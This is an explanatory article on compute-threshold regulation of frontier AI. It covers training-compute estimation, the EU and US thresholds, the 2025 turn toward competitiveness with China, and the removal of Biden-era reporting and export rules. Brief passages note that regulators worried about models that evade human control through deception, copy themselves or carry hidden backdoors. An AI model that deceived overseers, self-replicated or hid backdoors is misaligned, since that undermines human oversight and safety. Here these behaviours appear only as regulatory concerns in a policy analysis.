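# The 2025 competitiveness turn against compute-triggered regulation of frontier AI

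## What a compute trigger is and which ones existed in January 2025

A compute trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties on an AI developer once training a model has used more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the United States adopted one in October 2023 at 10^26. Both concern frontier AI, the models at or near the largest scale at the time, so they affect a small group of companies that includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

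During 2025 politicians and companies argued that compute-triggered rules slow innovation and help China, and the argument changed policy in Washington, Brussels and London. To judge that argument, readers need to know what the triggers counted and what they required developers to do. The obligations varied widely. One trigger would have required a company to file quarterly reports, while another could have stopped it from releasing a model.

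### Training compute

A developer trains a model by running a large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. This takes arithmetic, nearly all of it multiplication and addition of decimal numbers, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

This total is a number of operations, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^25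 operations within a week would take about 53,000 chips, and reaching 10^26 would take more than half a million. A real training run would need more, because its chips spend much of their time below full speed.

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a developer can estimate the total number of training operations from two numbers it chooses before training starts, the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model will train on.

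C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, the model processes each token to make a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six per parameter for each token.

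The formula is an approximation that leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, which is a small share of the total in large models. It also has to be adjusted for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for a given token, so such a model can be much bigger than its training compute suggests. With that adjustment, the estimate is still standard, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, teaches it in the same form.

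Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because Meta published the inputs. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26, so the model is above one trigger and below the other. At 405 billion parameters, Meta passed 10^25 after about 4 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10^23, far below both thresholds.

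A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, used about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, so long as the developer believes the estimate is right to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold, but it could move a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP across an American-style threshold, or one at 9 × 10^24 across the European one.

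Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic, and in January 2025 there was no agreed standard. The EU's cumulative total includes pre-training (the main run on bulk data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards that shapes the model's behaviour) and the generation of artificial training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one.

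Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. As of 2024, they wrote, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, and the largest share they knew of for a big model was about 14 percent. They also argued that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each would have to measure the compute again. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, took a middle course and would have counted a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the fine-tuning alone used about 3 × 10^25 operations.

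### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers would like to know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure this before the model exists, and testers who examine it afterwards may use different methods and reach different answers. By contrast, a company planning a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of chips, has a good estimate of the training compute before the run begins.

EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A developer can learn that it will cross the threshold well before training ends. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could later check the developer's compute figure against the bills without seeing the model or its data.

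Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a trigger will therefore get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. This makes training compute harder to game than a score on a published test, which a company can raise or lower without changing much else.

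Training at this scale costs so much that universities and small companies cannot afford to reach the trigger, and nobody reaches it by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assume a cheap rental rate of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, and they count only the final run, without staff. The European Commission gives a higher figure of tens of millions of euros at 10^25.

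A fixed compute threshold protects smaller companies less over time, though, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, by Heim and Koessler's figures. California's legislators addressed this in SB 1047 by limiting the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

The threshold determines how many developers a law covers. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 by 2017, compared with more than 200 when the article was written. It placed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above 10^25 and reported no known model above 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered models already on sale, while the American threshold of 10^26 would apply only to future ones.

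A known weakness of compute triggers is that compute measures danger only indirectly. Compute is loosely related to prediction error, prediction error to ability, and ability to risk, which is why even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute triggers, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability, and a small model trained on biological or chemical data may be dangerous even if its training compute is far below any general trigger.

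They propose using the trigger as a first filter. A developer that crosses it should come to the government's attention and have to examine the model, and the results should determine which costly safeguards the model needs. Some precautions could start at the trigger, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. On this view, an objection to compute as a measure is partly an objection to how much a law makes depend on it, which varies greatly between laws.

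### The duties a trigger can start

The duties fall on a scale of five steps, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Report to government. The developer gives officials information, usually in confidence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on training under way or planned for the next six months, on how they protected their models from theft, and on the results of their safety tests. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed.

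2. Publish. The developer gives the information to everyone. EU law, for instance, requires a public summary of the content used in training. This duty covers all general-purpose models and not just the largest, and the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

3. Test and mitigate. The developer has to look for severe risks and do something about them. Above 10^25, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out, it must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model and the hardware from attack, and report serious incidents.

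4. Submit to audit. Somebody outside the company checks whether it has done what it was supposed to do. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit of this sort.

5. Obtain permission, or refrain. The developer may not train, release or export a model until the government agrees, or may not do so at all. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a licence before deployment. A model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, went further for its top tier, with a safety plan and a permit before training or deployment; developers of smaller models would only have registered them and run benchmark tests.

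The first two steps are transparency duties, which require a developer to disclose information but not to meet any level of safety. The other three are substantive duties, because the developer has to act on the risk, let others inspect its work, or wait. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, belongs on the first step although it concerned safety tests, because it required companies to hand over their test results but did not set a standard that a model had to meet. The EU's rule for the largest models combines the first step with the third.

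A trigger can also be rebuttable or temporary. The European Commission's *Article 51* entry reproduces the official wording, under which a model above the 10^25 threshold is only "presumed" to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The American order set its threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions.

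### The triggers of January 2025

US rules changed during January 2025. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on chips and on the parameters of the most advanced models, a few days before President Biden left office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January. The revocation removed the basis for two rules that the department had proposed but never completed. In China, an early draft of an AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI". Britain had promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not published a bill.

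| Trigger | Number | Main duty | Legal status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; test, mitigate, secure, report incidents | In force, with these duties due to apply from 2 August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report to government | In force until its revocation on 20 January |
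| Commerce Department reporting rule | 10^26 operations, following the order | Report to government every quarter | Proposed in September 2024 |
| Commerce Department cloud rule | Left open | Cloud companies report foreign customers who train certain large models | Proposed in January 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 operations, closed-weight models only | Obtain a licence to export the parameters | Issued in January, with compliance due in May |
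| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Adopt safety plan; submit to audit; withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |

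## The case that frontier rules hand the race to China

Three days after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110, President Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave a group of White House officials 180 days to write an action plan, including David Sacks, a venture investor whom Trump had appointed special adviser on AI and crypto. The officials also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. Where agencies could not do this immediately, they were to grant every available exemption until they could. The order fills less than two pages and does not mention training compute.

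The White House then asked the public for ideas, and more than 8,700 submissions arrived, according to TechTarget, a technology news site. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (known as a16z) used theirs to set out an argument that Vice President JD Vance, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz also made in public. It has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will lead in economic and military power.
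2. China is close behind the United States.
3. Legal duties on the developers of the largest models slow the American leaders more than their Chinese rivals.
4. The dangers that these duties address are speculative, or existing law already covers them.

If all four are true, a compute-triggered duty risks a lot to prevent very little. But Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found the companies divided on which rules they wanted and on how to counter China.

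### AI leadership and national power

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump's January order called for, opens with a statement by Trump. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI could "reshape the global balance of power", which made technological dominance a matter of national security. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, said more bluntly in a Semafor interview, *The US 'must win' the AI race with China* (2025), that American companies should pursue growth and not hold back over possible harmful uses.

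OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), added a political argument. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that countries building on Chinese models would risk manipulation and Chinese demands for their users' data. On this view, it matters which country's models the world uses, even if the American ones are slightly better.

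The best reply is that a country can have the best models and get little power from them. The White House made this point in its own action plan, writing that the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but their slow adoption, especially in large organisations. It listed distrust and a lack of clear risk standards among the causes. If that is right, a few months' lead in training matters less than how quickly hospitals, factories and armies put the models to use. A compute trigger does not apply to any of them, and rules that reduced distrust might even speed adoption. The reply is weaker for cyberattack and defence, where a short lead might give a real advantage.

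### China's position and the two readings of DeepSeek

Lehane wrote in March 2025 that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and let anyone download the parameters. Lehane thought R1 was no better than several American models, but he worried about how small the gap had become.

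Opponents of regulation cited R1 in support of their case. Within a week Sacks wrote on X that it showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) reported that some policymakers were calling R1 a new Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that started the space race. Perault, who heads AI policy at a16z, argued that Texas and California should not set rules for developing AI models, just as they had not set American space policy. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the episode a wake-up call in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* and offered Europe as the example of what happens to a technology industry under layers of precautionary rules.

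DeepSeek's R1 was weak evidence that regulation had slowed American developers. No compute trigger in the United States or Europe had yet imposed a substantive duty on a developer, so DeepSeek caught up for other reasons. R1 does support the more limited claim that a badly designed rule is riskier for a country whose rival is so close.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that month that R1 made export controls on chips more important, because a company this efficient would achieve more with more hardware. In its July response to the action plan, Anthropic again called for strict export controls, along with transparency standards for developers. Even Lehane's letter offers some support for stronger controls. He complained that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for identity fraud and other crimes, which a government could confirm only by testing models.

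R1 was awkward for supporters of compute triggers too. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A law using either threshold would not have covered the base of the model that alarmed Washington, unless it also let officials designate models below the threshold, as EU law does.

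### Do duties slow the leaders?

Lehane's best argument was that American states were passing laws, some modelled on the EU's, that are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. An American developer has offices, staff and money within a regulator's reach, while a Chinese company that posts its model online may have none of these. Even a modest duty then handicaps only the American company. The argument is less persuasive for companies that want to sell in a regulated market, because a government can make compliance a condition of sale, whatever the seller's nationality.

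In place of state laws, Lehane proposed a voluntary arrangement with the Commerce Department. Companies would share information and have access to secure government sites for testing. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state rules on frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) also argued that technical standards may work better than thresholds in law because they keep up with the technology.

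At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, contrasted America's light regulation of the early internet with Europe's heavier approach. He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to copy European rules.

A short delay might matter a lot if the field moves fast enough. Lehane wrote that the price of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that models take less and less time to improve. He did not apply these claims to regulation, but they are probably the best reason to worry about a rule that delays a release by three months. They also weaken the argument, because if the same ability costs a tenth as much a year later, rivals will soon be able to afford it, whatever rules the leader had to follow.

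The investors at a16z worried more about small companies, which they call "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) pointed out that some startups have no lawyer on staff, so reporting requirements that barely affect a large company could put them at a disadvantage. This is a good objection to many AI laws, but a poor one to a high compute trigger, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford a lawyer.

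a16z responded in an essay recommending thresholds based on revenue. It argued that small companies also try to build successful models, so a threshold based on compute or training cost will not reliably separate them from large ones. Guido Appenzeller, one of the firm's investing partners, said in a conversation published by a16z that any compute number in a law is "just a time bomb", since processors keep getting faster. The legal research group LawAI agreed that every threshold goes out of date, but concluded that lawmakers should make the number easy to change. For now, it preferred compute, combined with other measures, to tests based on a developer's size or type.

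Vance also said in Paris that the companies asking for safety regulation are often the ones already ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation slows the leaders. A rule could slow every American company, and small ones most, so that the leaders gained ground at home but lost it to China. Vance's remark also doesn't fit the submissions of March 2025, in which two of the leaders, OpenAI and Google, asked for protection from state rules.

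The language about Biden's order grew stronger over the year. In July the White House wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". In December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described it as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". The July wording is closer to the facts, because what the order required of developers based on compute was reporting. The objection was mostly that heavier duties might follow. That fear is reasonable, but it is an argument against adding those duties later and gives little reason to think that the reports slowed anyone down.

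### Are the risks speculative?

Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed that governments regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. They wrote that the law doesn't dictate how to build a computer but does punish people who use one to hurt someone. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade are already illegal, they argued, and a defendant cannot escape liability by blaming the AI. They wanted lawmakers to enforce those laws and fill any gaps instead of placing duties on developers out of "speculative fear". Google also argued that rules should depend on the use, since autocorrect is not as dangerous as software in an emergency room. It wrote that policymakers had paid too much attention to the risks of AI and too little to the downsides of bad regulation.

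This works well for harms that are common, limited and easy to trace to a person, but less well for the harms that compute triggers are meant to address. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, prosecution will not undo the damage, and no company could pay for it. The comparison with a computer also assumes a person who decides to do harm. The White House acknowledged in the action plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. When a model does something nobody intended, there may be no criminal to punish, and the developer was in the best position to find the problem beforehand.

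The administration also acknowledged in its plan that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and it named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Lehane wanted the federal government to coordinate standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them from such risks, and Google asked for protocols to identify the risks. The main disagreement with supporters of binding rules is therefore narrower than the phrase "speculative fear" suggests. Both companies accepted that somebody should test frontier models for these dangers, but they objected to a patchwork of state laws that would make them do it.

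### The Paris summit

The international version of this dispute began as AI summits shifted their focus from safety to innovation and investment. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, Britain and China all signed a declaration warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. On 10 and 11 February 2025, France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its organisers wanted to discuss innovation, investment, the environment and access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). France also hoped to attract money to Europe's AI industry, the Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The meetings were already becoming "less and less about safety", said an NPR presenter introducing Shivaram's (2025)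 report, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*.

Vance made the change explicit. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, but to talk about opportunity (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard and be free of ideological bias, that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, and that AI would create jobs. He also warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

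Vance did not dismiss safety altogether. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which is dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. According to lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he then added that concerns about safety do not disappear, but that governments should focus on the opportunity. He told Europeans which way Washington wanted them to go, but he made no case against the rules for the largest models and did not mention the AI Act or its compute threshold. The European laws he criticised by name were the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data.

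The AI Action Summit ended with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in which safety, the central subject at Bletchley, was one of many goals. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, improve work and make AI environmentally sustainable, as HRD reported in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

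China signed, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. Reports of the total vary, perhaps because some countries signed late. An early report, South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025), counted 58 countries. Climate Action, a sustainability events organiser, counted 61 countries and the two unions.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The United States had quite different reasons. The closest it came to explaining them was Vance's speech, in which he objected to regulation and to what he called authoritarian censorship. Neither government avoided a rule for frontier developers by refusing, because the declaration was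 not binding and contained no such rule.

### What the AI Action Plan contains

The White House published its plan, which Sacks co-wrote, on 23 July 2025. It recommends actions for federal agencies, and the policy archive AGORA, which lists it as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than companies.

To influence state laws, the plan says agencies with discretionary AI funding should consider how a state regulates AI, and limit its funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a state legislator could not tell from the plan whether a law requiring disclosure above 10^26 operations would cost the state federal funding.

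For frontier models, the plan gives the main role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate American models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers. It would also check foreign models for hidden backdoors, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The authors expected dangers found in American models to show what rivals would soon have, which makes testing part of the race with China as well as a precaution.

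The plan does not require American developers to take part. Research institutions with federal funding, however, would have to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted this rule enforced because it did not think voluntary promises were enough. It considered the biological risk serious enough to bind laboratories that buy DNA, but left cooperation voluntary for developers of models that might help design a pathogen.

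The plan often mentions computing power, mainly as something to supply at home and deny to adversaries. It proposes a financial market in which startups and academics could buy time on large clusters without long contracts. It also calls for tighter export controls, including location verification for chips. It does not propose a compute trigger, reporting duty or other test for deciding which models count as frontier. CAISI would therefore depend on developers to volunteer that a very large training run was under way, information the government would have received through the reports under Biden's order.

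The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had asked in its submission for federal capacity to evaluate models and for American leadership in open-source AI (IFP, 2025). The plan includes both, and the support for open models surprised people more than the evaluation capacity did.

### Open weights and duties after release

Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described the move towards open-source AI as a surprise and a possible opportunity for countries like Britain. Chinese companies can download American open-weight models as easily as anyone else. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration had worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

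The White House decided that adoption mattered more. It argued in the plan that startups can adapt open models without depending on a supplier, that businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and that academics need them for research. The United States also gains influence if the world's companies and universities standardise on American open models. Many startups were already building on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. A rule that discouraged American companies from releasing open models would leave more of that market to Chinese companies.

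Publishing a model's parameters also conflicts with many duties that a compute trigger can impose. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can look for misuse, block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the parameters, copies run on machines it cannot see. Users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them.

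Some of the EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are hard to apply to open models after release. Meta can evaluate an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B before release as thoroughly as a closed one. Once the model is out, protecting its parameters from theft makes no sense, because Meta has given them away. Meta can report a serious incident only if somebody tells the company about it, and it can reduce a newly found risk in the next version but not in the copies already in use.

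A legislator can apply the full set of duties to open models anyway, which in practice discourages open release. Exempting them, as Biden's AI Diffusion Rule did, avoids that but leaves the models that are hardest to control with the fewest duties. The remaining option is to impose the duties before release, while the developer still controls the model. Supporters of binding rules have a strong argument for this option, because a developer that cannot take a model back has more reason to test it first.

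The White House wrote in the plan that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer". A law could require the developer to test the model and publish the results without contradicting that position, unless it also let a regulator stop the release.

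## The two federal compute triggers that Washington removed

The executive branch issued both Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Rule without a vote in Congress, so the next administration could drop them the same way. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. In May his Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. A third federal trigger, in a Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, stayed in force.

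### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, attack software automatically or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. In practice, the duty to report depended on the order's interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023).

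Companies had to report their training plans, security measures, test results and who held the model parameters. Until official testing guidance appeared, they also had to report the results of any tests in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

The order had a hardware trigger too. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total power, even if they never trained a model on it. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That is the rated speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. Running flat out, the cluster would reach the threshold for models in under 12 days:

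10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Surveys under the Act usually ask about employment, supply chains and finances, so questions about biological weapons stretched the Act beyond its usual use. The Commerce Department argued in its 2024 Federal Register proposal that military suppliers would have to build frontier AI models into their products, so officials needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The department also appealed to competitiveness, writing that other countries were putting such models to military use and that the reports would show whether the government should stimulate their development at home.

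The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, got its first answers from a compulsory survey that it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September BIS proposed to make the reports regular. A company would send a short notice each quarter, BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

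BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, the working time of two or three employees. The estimate may have been low, since BIS could ask about more than the topics it listed. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each of 15 companies sharing the work would need fewer than two full-time staff.

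Security was a better objection than cost, because a government file describing the leading companies' training plans and defences would be an obvious target for spies. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it.

The quarterly reports never began, because Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had completed the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, he did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The Commerce Department could still survey companies under the Defense Production Act, because a 2012 order had delegated that power to it, but it no longer had instructions to ask about AI.

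The answers to the 2024 survey are confidential under the Act, which forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. It is unclear whether anyone in government kept using the answers after January 2025, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials ever learned of a danger from them.

### Classification 4E091

American export controls give each listed item a classification number, which exporters use to look up whether they need a licence for a given destination. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, added the number 4E091 for the parameters, or "weights", of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

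BIS exempted open-weight models of any size. Another Commerce agency, the NTIA, had earlier found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting them. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. The threshold was therefore adjustable, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) notes, and would rise as open models improved.

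The licence requirement for models above the threshold applied worldwide, and BIS would review every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. They could receive the weights without a licence anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if they stored the weights in a facility that met specified security standards.

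If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, American export law still applied to the weights and to any fine-tuned version. BIS also told cloud companies to be wary of customers from outside the allied group who wanted to train such a model, and to ask whether those customers planned to export it.

Suppose an American company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in January 2025. The model is above 10^26, and its developer has not published the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models of the time, had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth as much. Classification 4E091 would have covered the closed model from the compliance date of 15 May. The developer could still have sold it to American customers, and sold access to it around the world from American data centres, because the weights would not have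 left the country. The need for a licence would have depended on who received the file, and where:

| Recipient of the weights | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| British company, in Britain | No, if storage meets the security standards |
| American company, in its own data centre in Brazil | No, if storage meets the security standards |
| Brazilian company, in Brazil or in Britain | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
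| Any company, in China | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The result could change without any change to the model. If someone later published an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the closed model would no longer be the more powerful one, at least as measured by training compute. By that measure, an equally good open model trained with less compute would make no difference.

### The chip quotas

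Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained under strict controls. Most other countries each got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips, and data centres that BIS had approved got further allowances. Small orders, up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year for one customer, did not count towards the quota.

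Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. Governments also objected, including some U.S. partners and allies.

### Rescission by press release

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stymie American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to a briefing by Kharon, a trade-risk data company. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule while the department prepared a formal repeal.

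The older controls on chips stayed in force (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). BIS also issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, and another advised companies on how to stop chips from being diverted to China.

The third was about chips for training AI models. General controls that already existed can require a company to get a licence because of what it knows about how its product will be used (Reed Smith, 2025). BIS applied this to companies that know a customer will use their chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. The policy has no compute threshold, so it applies to even a small model for Chinese military intelligence. It doesn't apply to a huge model for a Chinese retailer, although other chip controls might. It also depends on the seller finding out what the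 customer intends, which a customer with military plans will try to hide.

### Eighteen months on the books

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress for review.

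The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. In its May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final. But GAO concluded that the refusal to enforce was final because it applied to everyone and suspended their duties at once. GAO cited the department's statement that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The department therefore had to submit the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it could take effect.

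The decision did not revive enforcement, but it left exporters in an awkward position. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. Companies that had relied on the press release could argue that they had acted in good faith, but they still had to consider the risk that officials would change their minds.

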